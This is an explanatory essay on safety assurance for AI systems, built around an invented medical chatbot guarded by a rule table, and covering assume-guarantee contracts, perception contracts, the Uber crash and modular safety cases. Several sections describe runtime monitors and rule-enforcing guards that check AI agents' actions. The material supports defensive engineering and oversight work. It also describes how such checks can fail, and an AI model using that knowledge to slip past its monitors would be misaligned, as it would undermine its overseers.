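Preece's *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems* reports that later tools found faults in systems that companies were already using. But a checker still needs knowledge of the subject. In one of Preece's examples, the rules imply that an enrolled teaching assistant is both staff and a student, which is a contradiction only if the domain experts have declared that nobody can be both.

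### Rules that depend on earlier events

A table applied to one message at a time can miss a danger that builds up over a conversation. If a user asks at nine, ten and eleven o'clock whether it is all right to take two painkillers, each message looks like an ordinary medication question. Kaptein and colleagues make the same point about AI agents in companies. Reading a confidential database and emailing an outsider may each be fine alone, but doing one after the other may leak data. They solve this by keeping a short running record, such as the most sensitive data the agent has read so far, and using it in the rules. The chatbot could record how many medication questions the user has asked in the past day. If the record has only a few possible values, the team can still try every combination.

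Timing can also create conflicts that no single row shows. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a system that monitors patients' vital signs. One rule required it to track a patient outdoors, and another to respect the patient's current consent. When a patient narrowed their consent during outdoor tracking, the system became stuck because it could neither continue nor stop without breaking a rule. The chatbot could face a similar conflict if a user withdrew consent to share the conversation after a transfer had begun.

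An automated checker found the monitoring conflict before anyone deployed the system. The checker, described in *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), translates rules of the form "when this happens, then do that, unless..." into logic, searches for conflicts and gaps, and identifies the rules responsible. Only eight people took part in the preliminary study of the checker. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) reports that lawyers, ethicists and regulators can use this rule language. It also reports that people without technical training find a related checker's counterexamples hard to interpret. Someone therefore still has to explain each conflict to the people who can decide how to resolve it.

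### Whether they are the right rules

Suppose the chatbot passes every check. A pharmacist joins a conversation at ten to six, answers one question and goes home at six. Twenty minutes later, the user asks whether it is safe to take another tablet. The last column of the table still applies because a human has joined, so the chatbot stays silent.

The software has followed its rules exactly, and a proof would confirm this. The mistake is in the rule, which should include a check that a human is still present. A pharmacist who works those shifts would probably notice that the check is missing, but a software assessor who compares the code with the table has no reason to look for it.

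Bloomfield and Rushby use *validation* for the work of showing that a system's requirements would make it safe in its real surroundings. *Verification* then shows that the system meets those requirements. It has three parts:

- *Intent:* the specification, here the rule table, satisfies the requirements.
- *Correctness:* the code does what the specification describes.
- *Innocuity:* anything else in the code, such as the unused parts of a software library, does no unacceptable harm.

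In principle, people can verify a system with perfect accuracy, because verification compares two precise descriptions. Validation, however, compares a description with the world, and nobody has a complete account of what frightened users will type or when pharmacists go home. A proof can only start from the requirements people have written down.

| Question | Who can judge it |
|---|---|
| Does the code give the right answer for all 243 combinations? | Software assessor |
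| Can any text reach the user without passing through the guard? | Software assessor |
| Is a leaflet passage a good enough answer to a medication question? | Pharmacist |
| What should the chatbot do when it cannot classify a message? | Clinician |
| Must the operator contact anyone when a minor mentions self-harm? | Lawyer |

Domain experts can judge the rules by reading invented conversations that include the chatbot's replies, with awkward cases such as the pharmacist's departure among them. They also need the authority to decide. The World Economic Forum's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions* (2026) imagines a thunderstorm closing an air taxi's planned route, and asks who decides what "safest" means. Engineers can show that the aircraft is able to choose another route, but they can't show that it has the right to do so.

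Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Governable AI*, build this division of expertise into their design. Technical experts build a general program that checks an AI's commands against rules and replaces forbidden commands with safe ones. Domain specialists write the rules in nearly natural language, and a public body approves them. For a self-driving car, the specialists might be transport experts and the public body a traffic agency. The rules may not contain probabilities or call themselves in loops, and the program handles only a limited set of inputs. Wang and colleagues propose to test the program exhaustively and verify it formally.

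Their security proof shows where the technical work ends. It assumes that some rule set *r* exists for which, whatever command *c* the AI issues in state *s*,

rectify(*c*, *r*, *s*) ∈ AcceptableCommand(*s*).

In words, correcting the command according to the rules always produces an acceptable command. The proof then uses digital signatures to show that the system has loaded the rules that officials signed, but it does not show that those rules are adequate. Wang and colleagues assume that the rules are complete, and *The Two Boundaries* (2026) acknowledges that guaranteeing enforcement does not determine which policies to enforce.

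Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, to plan routes across grid maps with blocked squares. With no rules enforced, the model succeeded on 90% of the smallest maps and 10% of the largest. When a program rejected each illegal move and asked for another, the model succeeded on all the maps. The rules were obvious and the program had the locations of the blocked squares, so the test could not reveal wrong rules or mistakes in perception.

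Wang and colleagues also expect governance experts to update rules without technical help. That seems optimistic, because a new rule can conflict with old ones. In the ONCOCIN example, somebody had just added one rule and deleted another. Under a safer procedure, a pharmacist drafts the change, the automatic checks run again, and a software assessor is called in if any fail.

### Gates and combined scores

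Rules can either forbid an output outright or count against it in a total. *ADMITBench*, which evaluates AI advice in industrial plants, uses outright bans. It converts each recommendation into a structured record and applies five gates:

- The record is complete and valid.
- The evidence is available and up to date.
- The recommendation addresses the relevant hazard or refers the decision to someone else.
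- The action is within the AI's authority and follows the plant's procedures.
- The predicted physical consequences are acceptable.

Only recommendations that pass every gate are scored and ranked by usefulness and other qualities, so a clear explanation cannot make up for exceeding the AI's authority. An AI might correctly diagnose a loss of cooling in a reactor and still fail because its proposed action relies on a suspect flow reading. An AI can pass without proposing a repair, since checking a measurement, waiting and alerting a human are all valid actions. In one test case, the AI lacks the authority to act, and alerting a human is the only correct response.

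The August 2026 white paper reports no results for any AI model. It includes two sets of plant rules from the same project, one for a chemical reactor and one for a distillation column. These show that engineers can implement the gates, but not how much bad advice the gates would catch. *ADMITBench* also evaluates recommendations offline, whereas the chatbot's guard has to act on each message as it arrives.

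Kaptein and colleagues combine scores instead. Each policy *j* gives a proposed action a probability *π*<sub>j</sub> of breaking that policy, and the combined score is

*v* = 1 − (1 − *π*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *π*<sub>2</sub>)...(1 − *π*<sub>n</sub>).

If twenty policies each give an action a score of 0.05, the combined score is 0.64, so the action might be blocked even though each individual score is low. The formula also treats the policies as independent, so near-duplicate policies count the same concern repeatedly. Suwa and colleagues warned of this effect in expert systems that added up evidence from redundant rules.

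An expert who reviews the policies one at a time cannot foresee such results. Kaptein and colleagues recognise the problem and recommend that new policies only log their scores at first. The company Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with has built an implementation, but its scores indicate severity and nobody has calibrated them as probabilities. For the chatbot, a table is easier to validate because a pharmacist can see the outcome of each combination.

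### Must the rules be deterministic?

A deterministic rule always gives the same output for the same input. Kaptein and colleagues argue that the rules must be deterministic, because otherwise an auditor could not reproduce a decision from the log and nobody could guarantee compliance.

This is a good reason to prefer deterministic rules, but determinism is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary. A neural network with fixed weights can be deterministic, yet nobody can list all its possible inputs or read the reasons for its outputs. *ADMITBench* uses deterministic checks and states that they make execution reproducible, not that the engineering judgements behind them are correct. For example, a rule that leaves the chatbot silent after the pharmacist goes home would give the same result every time, even though that result is wrong.

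Some randomness is also harmless. The operator might send one general conversation in a hundred, chosen at random, to a pharmacist for review. This stays within the chatbot's rules because the table permits a transfer in every general conversation that no human has joined. An auditor can reproduce the decision if the log records the random number.

Kaptein and colleagues similarly treat one AI agent's verdict on another as a recorded event that a deterministic policy can consult. The policy's decision can be reproduced from the record, but the verdict may still vary between runs. The chatbot's classifier has the same position in the design, so deterministic rules do not make the whole chatbot deterministic.

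Every possible outcome of the rules must therefore be permitted, and the log must contain enough to reproduce each decision. Deterministic rules are the simplest way to meet both conditions, and they are sufficient for the chatbot's table.

### Segregated software in standards

Certifying the table would be of little use if a fault in the language model could overwrite it or stop it from running. Safety standards therefore let engineers assess parts of a system separately only if the engineers can show that the parts are protected from one another. If regulators treat the chatbot as a medical device, the relevant standard is IEC 62304, which covers how manufacturers develop and maintain medical software. It classifies software from A (lowest risk) to C (a failure could cause death or serious injury).

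Software items in one system can have different classes if the manufacturer gives a reason for each class and explains how it keeps the items separate. LDRA, which sells testing tools, quotes these conditions in its article *How software segregation minimizes the impact of AI/ML on safety-critical software*. The items don't have to run on separate hardware, because the 2015 amendment accepts any mechanism that prevents one item from "negatively affecting another". ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, has a similar requirement called freedom from interference.

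For the chatbot, segregation could mean running the language model in a separate process that cannot change the guard's memory or use up its computing time. Segregation would not justify a low class for the classifier, because a missed overdose could lead to a death. LDRA also recommends checking any data from an AI component. Such a check can reject an emergency score of 1.7, which is impossible, but cannot detect that a score of 0.002 should have been 0.4.

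Complying with IEC 62304 does not show that the rules are right either. CENELEC's *Medical device software* (2015), the European text of the amendment, states that the standard does not cover validation and final release of a medical device, even one that consists entirely of software. It refers manufacturers to other standards for that work, including IEC 82304-1.

In the draft second edition of IEC 62304, Level I would essentially replace class A, and Level II would replace classes B and C (NSF, *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition*, 2025). In October 2026, IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026) still listed it as a draft, which manufacturers cannot use to claim conformity. Critical Software reports that the final-draft stage began in May 2026 and that the IEC forecasts publication in early to mid 2027. Under the new levels, class B and C items would be in the same category even if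 separated, so manufacturers would gain most from segregation where they can show that an item belongs in Level I.

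## Writing the contract between classifier and rules

The chatbot's classifier and its rule table can each pass review and still not fit together. The claim for the classifier was that it misses at most 1% of emergencies among adults writing in English. The rule table also covers minors, and allows them free text when the class is "general question". Nobody has measured how often the classifier misses emergencies in minors' messages. The reviews could miss this gap because the statistician had no reason to read the rule table and the pharmacist had no reason to read the test plan.

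Engineers use contracts to find such gaps. A contract states what a component assumes about its inputs and surroundings, and what it guarantees when those assumptions hold.

### Assumptions and guarantees

Let the classifier's contract have the assumption *A*<sub>1</sub> and the guarantee *G*<sub>1</sub>, and the rules' contract *A*<sub>2</sub> and *G*<sub>2</sub>. The team has to show that:

1. whenever *A*<sub>1</sub> holds, the classifier delivers *G*<sub>1</sub>;
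2. *G*<sub>1</sub> implies *A*<sub>2</sub>;
3. whenever *A*<sub>2</sub> holds, the rules deliver *G*<sub>2</sub>.

So *G*<sub>2</sub> holds whenever *A*<sub>1</sub> does, and nobody has to analyse the classifier and the rules as one program. This is called assume-guarantee reasoning. If a new classifier meets the same contract, the proof about the rules still holds.

The chatbot fails at step 2 because the rules need a miss rate of 1% among all users, and the classifier's guarantee covers only adults. The team could fix this by testing the classifier on another 299 emergencies, all from minors, and extending the guarantee if it catches every one. This is better than making the rules treat every message from a minor as "unknown", which would send the emergency message to a fourteen-year-old who asks about sleep.

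Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, give the standard definitions, which treat *A* and *G* as sets of behaviours. A component *M* correctly implements a contract if

behaviours of *M* ⊆ *G* ∪ not-*A*,

so everything it does either meets the guarantee or happens when the assumption is false. A contract is *consistent* if some component could implement it, and *compatible* if some surroundings could satisfy its assumption.

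Under this definition, a component satisfies the contract whatever it does once the assumption fails. The classifier team could therefore make its job easier by adding the assumption that users describe their symptoms clearly. The contract would then not cover the message about the heart pills, and the classifier could miss it without violating the contract. The rule owners should accept an assumption only if another component guarantees it or something can detect when it fails.

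Xiao and colleagues built software that monitors AI agents, which are language models that act by calling other programs, and distinguishes failed assumptions from broken guarantees. In one of their examples, the assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorisations, and the guarantee is that the agent keeps refunds within the authorised limit. If the authorisation was invalid, investigators should look at the service. If it was valid and the agent still refunded too much, the agent is at fault. The software can also leave a requirement undecided while a session is running. If the agent must eventually respond to an event, a missing response counts as a failure only when the session ends. That would be too late for a chatbot transferring someone to a human, so its contract needs time limits.

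Software can check from a log whether a report arrived on time, but not whether a message came from someone in danger. The part of the contract about danger therefore has to be a statement about many messages. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) sketches such a contract for a robot that visits people in their rooms. Three layers check the robot's plan, its current surroundings and its movements, and each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption. The middle layer gives a yes-or-no verdict on each situation, for example by blocking a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. Its guarantee is still a probability, because it covers a whole population of situations.

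The chatbot's guarantee also has to be a probability. Its rules can ensure only that people in an emergency receive a leaflet no more often than the classifier misses an emergency.

### The chatbot's contract

The numbers below are invented, like the chatbot, but a real contract would need an entry in every row.

| Clause | Wording |
|---|---|
| Meaning of the classes | *Emergency or self-harm:* the user, or someone the user describes, needs emergency care within the hour or has expressed thoughts of self-harm. *Medication question:* not an emergency, and the answer depends on a medicine. *General question:* neither of these. |
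| Meaning of the scores | Each score is the probability, from 0 to 1, that the class is correct, given the whole conversation so far. |
| Operational design domain | Messages in English, of up to 300 words, from users aged 13 or over. |
| Miss rates | At most 1% of emergencies, for adults and minors separately. At most 5% of medication questions. Both apply at thresholds no higher than 0.01 for emergencies and 0.1 for medication questions. |
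| False restrictions | At most 2% of messages that are not emergencies, at exactly those thresholds. |
| Response time | Scores arrive within two seconds. The rules treat a late report as "unknown". |
| Successive messages | A change of class never deletes earlier messages or earlier reports. |
| Outside the domain | The classifier reports "unknown" for every message over 300 words and for at least 95% of messages in other languages. |

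The classifier team guarantees the miss rates, but those rates depend on thresholds that the rule owners set. Lowering the emergency threshold will not increase missed emergencies, though it may push false restrictions above 2%. If the rule owners raise the threshold, the promised miss rate no longer applies. Unless the contract includes the thresholds, a rule owner could invalidate the classifier's guarantee by changing one.

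The last row needs a second, weaker contract, which assumes only that some text has arrived. A message in Polish breaks the first contract's assumption that messages are in English, which cancels every guarantee that depends on it, including any promise to report "unknown". The second contract's two promises differ in strength, because ordinary software can count words without error, but recognising the language of a short, misspelled message is a learned judgement that will sometimes be wrong. The chatbot cannot detect a user who lied about being over 13, so the operator has to look for such cases in samples of conversations.

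The contract also needs to say whether the miss rate counts messages or conversations. Suppose someone in danger sends four messages, and the classifier recognises the last three. It has missed a quarter of the messages but none of the conversations, and whether that is good enough depends on how the chatbot replied to the first message. Bensalem and colleagues describe contracts that hold with a stated probability over any window of *k* steps. A similar contract for the chatbot might require that, in 99% of emergencies, the classifier reports the emergency no later than the second message that reveals it. This claim differs from the one in the table and needs a different test, in which each case is a conversation.

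The clause on successive messages covers a user who asks about the heart pills and then writes, "never mind, how much sleep does a teenager need?" The new message is a general question on its own, but a classifier that also uses the earlier messages can still give it a high emergency score. The rule owners might also decide that once the chatbot has sent the emergency message, only a human may return the conversation to free text.

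### Agreeing on what the reports mean

Two components can exchange data in the correct format but interpret it differently. Suppose the classifier reports 0.08, meaning 8%, but the author of the rules expected percentages and set the threshold at 1, meaning 1%. The rules would treat the score as 0.08% and let the message through. A check that scores are valid numbers would not catch this error.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends that the contract define each term and specify the units, how long a report is valid, how uncertainty is expressed and how unknown cases are handled. A component that reports a pedestrian should also pass on the evidence and the conditions in which its classification is reliable. Otherwise the components that receive the report may treat an uncertain prediction as fact.

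One test message with a known score would expose the confusion over percentages. Differences over what words mean are harder to find. If a user writes that her father's chest is tight, a clinician labelling messages might choose "general question" because the user herself is well. The rule owners probably assumed that her father counts. Before agreeing the contract, the two teams could each label the same fifty borderline messages and discuss every disagreement. This would produce wording such as "or someone the user describes".

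### Perception contracts

A report may be wrong even when both teams agree on what it means. The rules should be safe for every report that the classifier might plausibly give, including mistaken ones. Researchers working on camera-guided vehicles have a formal method for this, called a *perception contract*.

For example, a car might use a neural network to stay in its lane. The car's true state *x* includes its distance from the centre of the lane, and *e* stands for conditions such as fog. The network outputs an estimate *h*(*x*, *e*), a controller *g* turns it into a steering command, and *f* gives the car's next state. Engineers also work out a set *R* of safe states. From every state in *R*, at least one steering command keeps the car in *R*.

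The perception contract *M* assigns to each true state a set of reports, *M*(*x*). If the car is half a metre left of centre, for example, *M*(*x*) might contain every estimate between 0.3 and 0.7 metres. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, state the two conditions it must meet:

- *Conformance:* for every *x* in *R* and every condition *e* that the contract covers, *h*(*x*, *e*) is in *M*(*x*).
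- *Correctness:* for every *x* in *R* and every report *y* in *M*(*x*), the next state *f*(*x*, *g*(*y*)) is in *R*.

A car that starts in *R* then stays there, because the network's report at each step is one that the contract allows and the controller is safe for every such report. Engineers can prove correctness from the physics of the car because it doesn't involve the network, but they usually have to test conformance on data because it is a claim about the network. A wider *M*(*x*) makes conformance easier to achieve but correctness harder, because the controller has to handle larger errors.

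Miao and colleagues used this idea to correct errors while a car is driving. The car's true state is unknown at that point, so they reversed the contract. Given a report *y*, their software finds all the states that could have produced it and acts as if the car were in the most dangerous one. If the camera-based estimate of the distance to the vehicle ahead is 20 metres, but the true distance could be anything from 12 to 25, the car behaves as though the distance were 12.

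The method was tested in a driving simulator, on a car that had to follow another vehicle without hitting it or leaving its lane. The 54 scenarios combined three roads, six weather conditions and three controllers. Five of the weather conditions were deliberately severe rain and fog.

| What the controller received | Safe scenarios, out of 54 |
|---|---|
| The true state | 54 |
| The neural networks' reports | 9 |
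| The reports with the correction | 42 |

Without correction, only the nine clear-weather scenarios were safe. The correction made 33 of the other 45 (73%) safe. In those 33, the cars took on average 2.8% longer than cars that received the true state, so the method did not achieve safety by slowing them drastically.

In all 12 remaining scenarios, the logs showed that conformance had failed at some point. The safety theorem assumes conformance, so these failures do not contradict it. The team had estimated the reversed contract from about 5,000 pairs of true states and reports, and on test data the predicted states included the true one only 91.2% of the time. An 8.8% failure rate is high for a car that needs a new estimate many times a second. The controller also seems to matter, since nine of the 12 failures involved the same steering method and another method had none.

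A failure of conformance can show engineers where the operational design domain should end. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) analysed an aircraft landing by camera and a drone flying through gates. Its method finds the conditions in which the contract guarantees safety, and can also find conditions that may break it, such as a sun low on the horizon. Engineers can also vary the error margin with the state of the system, because a network may be accurate in some states and poor in others. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) fits statistical bounds of this kind. In its case study, a simulated car climbing a hill, they left a much smaller range of possible future states to check than bounds that varied only with time.

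For the chatbot, *M* is a short table.

| True class | Reports that the contract allows |
|---|---|
| Emergency or self-harm | Emergency or self-harm, unknown |
| Medication question | Emergency or self-harm, unknown, medication question |
| General question | Any |

Correctness follows from the earlier checks on the rule table, because the rules never permit an output that the true class forbids for any of these reports. Conformance is weaker, because up to 1% of emergencies and 5% of medication questions will produce a report outside the table. There is also no equation like *f* for how a person's condition changes, so the check covers one reply at a time and cannot show that a whole conversation stays safe.

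### How the Uber car used its classifications

The Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona kept changing how it classified her. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, described what the rest of the system did with each classification.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Where the software expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Nowhere |
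| 4.2 | Vehicle (lidar) | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle (lidar) | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating (lidar) | Along the left lane or nowhere, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other (lidar) | Nowhere, but partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the car's own lane, fully in its path |

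Bloomfield and Rushby blame the changes in class on how the car combined its sensors, which they say favoured first one sensor system, then another. The NTSB's timeline fits this only at 5.2 seconds, when lidar replaced radar. Every later class came from lidar, so combining the sensors better might not have kept the class steady.

The prediction software relied on an object's past positions and on a typical goal for its class, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the past positions, and with them the evidence that the woman was walking steadily across the road.

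Prediction therefore assumed that an object's class would stay the same, but perception did not guarantee this. The contract lacked a clause that an object keeps its identity and past positions when its class changes. Uber added this after the crash. Guaranteeing that the class never changes would have been worse, because perception could then never correct an early mistake. The chatbot's clause on successive messages serves the same purpose.

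The two parts of the software also used the class "other" differently. Perception assigned it to objects it could not identify. Prediction gave those objects no goal, treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. At 1.5 seconds, with the woman partly in its lane, the car planned to steer around her on the right, as though she would stay where she was. By 1.2 seconds she had moved and the plan was no longer possible.

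Even the correct class might not have been enough, because the software assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only when they were near a crosswalk. It could have predicted her path from her speed, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

The braking software depended on an attentive operator, but no part of the system guaranteed one. To avoid braking hard for false alarms, the software waited one second after detecting an emergency, so that it could recheck the hazard or the operator could take over. It didn't alert the operator when that second began. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. When the wait ended, the car could no longer stop within its braking limit, and its designers had not allowed it to brake hard just to soften a collision. It hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour. Uber had a camera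 pointing at the operator, but the NTSB found that the company rarely checked what its operators were doing.

NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes a simulation that ran the sensor data from the crash through Uber's September 2018 software. The new version recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. Uber ran the simulation itself. The new version also included many other changes, so the result does not show how much the retained positions contributed.

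### Assumptions missing from published guarantees

Unstated assumptions about perception are common in research as well. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) reviews 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on the control, verification and runtime assurance of systems such as vehicles and robots. It extracts 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees and assigns at least one label to each. Safety was the most common guarantee label, at 27%. Of the assumption labels, 53.8% concerned the mathematical model of the system and only 8.5% concerned sensing or perception.

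Perception assumptions were also used less often to support safety guarantees than to support claims about performance or feasibility, even though missing an obstacle can obviously make a vehicle unsafe. Li and colleagues conclude that many analyses assume accurate sensing without saying so. They point to an exception by Yang and Ozay, whose safety proof requires that at most *k* measurements are missing in any run of *m*, which an engineer can test on a real sensor.

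The percentages are rough. Li and colleagues labelled the papers by hand, and they warn that their broad label for modelling assumptions may include some about perception. Their search probably favoured papers on modelling and verification. Authors may also have left assumptions out of their papers to fit a page limit, so the survey does not show that engineers omit them when they build real systems.

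Li and colleagues counted a statement as an assumption only if it could turn out to be false, which excluded statements such as "the environment behaves reasonably". The chatbot's team can apply the same test to its contract. "Users write normally" fails because nobody could say which message would prove it wrong, whereas the limits on language and length pass. Li and colleagues also ask researchers to report how a guarantee changes when an assumption weakens. The team could work out what happens if the classifier misses 2% of emergencies instead of 1%. If 1,000 people a year write to the chatbot in an emergency, up to 20 rather than up to 10 could receive a leaflet or free text instead of the emergency message. The rule owners should decide before release whether they would keep the chatbot running at the higher miss rate.

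## Assembling the safety argument for the whole system

The classifier's tests, the checks on the rule table and the contract between the two components each support a limited claim, but none of them shows that the chatbot is safe for its users. To justify that claim, the team has to connect the limited claims in a single assurance case and add whatever is missing.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

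*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three usual parts of a safety case. A *claim* is a true-or-false statement, such as "the classifier misses at most 1% of adults' emergencies". *Evidence* establishes facts, such as the results of the test on 299 emergencies. An *argument* is the reasoning that connects evidence to a claim, or several smaller claims to a larger one. Together they form a tree, with a claim about the whole system at the top and evidence at the bottom.

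A *defeater* is a reason the argument might fail. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), a manifesto for stricter assurance cases, distinguishes two kinds. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence is too weak for the claim, for example because the team tested an earlier version of the classifier. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as hospital records showing that the classifier missed 5% of overdoses. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) requires a finished case to refute every defeater or accept it openly as a remaining risk.

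Evidence can agree with a claim and still be nearly worthless, because it would probably have looked the same if the claim were false. One measure of its weight compares the probability of the evidence *e* when the claim *c* is true with its probability when *c* is false:

(P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not-*c*)) / (P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not-*c*)).

A first month without complaints about missed emergencies would be weak evidence that the chatbot's classifier meets its target. People rarely complain to a chatbot after an overdose, so the probability of no complaints might be 0.95 if the classifier meets its target and 0.90 if it doesn't. The measure is then about 0.03, where 0 means the evidence is worthless. A classifier that misses 0.1% of emergencies has a probability of about 0.74 of catching all 299 in a test, but one that misses 3% has a probability of only 0.0001. The measure is therefore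 almost 1 when a perfect test result is used to tell these two classifiers apart. Bloomfield and Rushby seldom recommend calculating the measure, and think rough judgements such as "low" and "high" are usually enough to expose weak evidence.

### Citing another team's claim

No one person can write or check the whole tree. *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction* (Kelly, 2001) describes how to divide it for aircraft whose functions share computers and can move between them. Writing a new safety case for every arrangement would have been too expensive, so Kelly extended the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a way of drawing safety arguments as diagrams, to let engineers build a case from separate modules.

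Each module has an interface that lists the claims the module supports, its evidence, the conditions it assumes, and what it needs from other modules. An *away goal* is a claim in one module that names another module as its support. The chatbot's top-level module could contain the away goal "the classifier meets its contract" and name the classifier's component subcase as the support. The pharmacist could then rely on that claim without reading the statistics, and the statistician could replace a test report without redrawing the rest of the argument.

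When engineers combine modules, they also have to check that the modules' evidence and assumed conditions are consistent. If the classifier's subcase assumes that 0.2% of messages are emergencies and the staffing plan assumes 0.05%, at least one figure is wrong, even though each module may look sound alone. Volunteers from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) now maintain Goal Structuring Notation. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard (Version 3)* (2021) defines it, and the group's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) lists revisions to the modular symbols and to the notation for challenging an argument.

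*A modular risk concept for complex systems* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2025) describes how two engineers at the Norwegian risk-management company DNV worked on a case for the safe navigation of an autonomous ferry. They first tried to write it as a single argument, but it needed too many claims with too many connections, and the companies involved did not necessarily want to show each other all their details. The engineers then divided the case into modules, with one for each contract and one for each link between a guarantee and the assumption that depends on it.

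A reviewer can then examine each contract and each link separately. On the ferry, one component guarantees data about obstacles, and the motion planner relies on that data to keep a safe distance. When examining this link, the reviewer might ask whether the component could meet its guarantee and still leave a kayak out of the data.

### The chatbot's top-level argument

The top claim is that the chatbot is acceptably safe for people aged 13 or over who write in English. Eight smaller claims support it.

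| Step | Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The hazard list includes every hazardous state that the chatbot could cause or should prevent. | Safety engineer, with clinicians, pharmacists, youth workers and users |
| 2 | If the chatbot's outputs meet their requirements, the risk from each listed hazard is acceptable. | Clinician, pharmacist and lawyer |
| 3 | The classifier meets its contract. | Clinician, statistician and machine-learning engineer |
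| 4 | For every report that the contract allows, the rules permit only outputs that meet the requirements. | Pharmacist, lawyer and software assessor |
| 5 | The classifier's guarantees cover everything the rules assume about its reports. | Safety engineer, with both teams |
| 6 | No text reaches the user without passing through the rules. | Software assessor |
| 7 | The emergency message and the transfer to a human are themselves safe. | Clinicians and the staff who take the transfers |
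| 8 | The components, staff and users do not interact in a way that causes a hazard even when the other claims hold. | Safety engineer, with the staff who run the service |

Only the claims about the classifier's contract and the rules' outputs come from the component subcases. The other claims make up the integration argument, which needs its own evidence. The argument also needs a number for "acceptable", which requires calculating how often the whole system fails.

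Bloomfield and Rushby want every step in such an argument to be *deductive*, meaning that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be true. Many existing cases are *inductive* and only make the larger claim likely. For example, "the chatbot handles every hazard on our list" implies "the chatbot is safe" only if the list is complete, so the team adds a *side claim* that the list is complete and supports it with separate evidence.

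An argument that divides a system into parts needs another side claim stating that the property in question carries over from the parts to the whole. This claim is often false. For example, every passenger in a lift can weigh less than the lift's limit while the group weighs more. When a team cannot yet close a gap in the argument, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest inserting an unsupported claim that reads "something missing here" so that everyone can see the problem.

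Deductive steps do not make the conclusion certain, because the smaller claims remain uncertain. If reviewers are 95% confident in each of the eight claims, and the claims are independent, they should be only about 66% confident in all eight. If the claims may not be independent, a cautious figure is 60%, found by subtracting the eight doubts of 5% from 100%. Treating either number as a measurement would be unwise. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined 12 published methods for calculating confidence in assurance cases and showed that all of them could give implausible results. The arithmetic is still useful as a warning that a long argument can be doubtful even when every claim in it looks fairly convincing.

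A case meets the manifesto's standard of *indefeasibility* when the team has dealt with every doubt it could find and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. People who have spent a year building a chatbot are poorly placed to look for such doubts, so the operator could ask a separate team to write a *countercase*, an argument that the chatbot is unsafe. The second team's task is easier because it needs only one strong defeater.

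### Completing the hazard list

Hazard analysts often begin with a list of prompts. In HAZOP, they ask what might happen if each output were late, wrong or absent. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that AI may require new prompts, such as "is a lie", "is biased" or "is offensive". For the chatbot, "late" leads analysts to consider a transfer that nobody answers, and "absent" leads them to consider a guard that crashes mid-conversation.

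These prompts apply to one output at a time. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, starts from the whole system, including its people. Analysts draw a diagram showing who or what controls each part and what feedback each controller receives. Then they ask how giving each command, withholding it or giving it at the wrong time could cause harm. On the chatbot's diagram, the rules can trigger a transfer to a human but get no signal when that person goes home. In the earlier example, this missing feedback left a user writing to an absent pharmacist.

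*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that a safety case cannot provide high assurance unless the team used some systematic method to find the hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite work by Jatho and colleagues, who applied STPA, one such method, to a machine-learned system for monitoring prescription drugs and to face recognition in criminal justice. In both cases they found previously unrecognised hazards arising from the way people and institutions used the systems.

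The wording of the hazards also affects how hard the list is to complete. Leveson's definition of a hazard, quoted in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), is narrower than the one used so far. She defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to an accident under some set of worst-case conditions in the system's surroundings. The chatbot's team might describe one hazard as "a person who needs emergency care is using the chatbot and has neither seen the emergency number nor reached a human". A missed overdose, a crashed guard and an absent pharmacist can all produce this state, so the team can recognise the danger, and perhaps prevent it, before anyone has thought of every cause. Showing the emergency number above each reply removes much of the danger, at least for users who still notice the number.

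The University of York's framework for autonomous systems adds an analysis for each side of the split. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) use one analysis to look for errors in the system's picture of the world that could lead to dangerous decisions, and the other to look for decisions that would be undesirable even if that picture were perfect. The results become safety requirements for the components, and the AMLAS cases for learned components link into a safety case for the whole system. McDermid and colleagues say their approach does not specify precisely how much evidence a case needs. They also had more experience with AMLAS than with the whole-system method.

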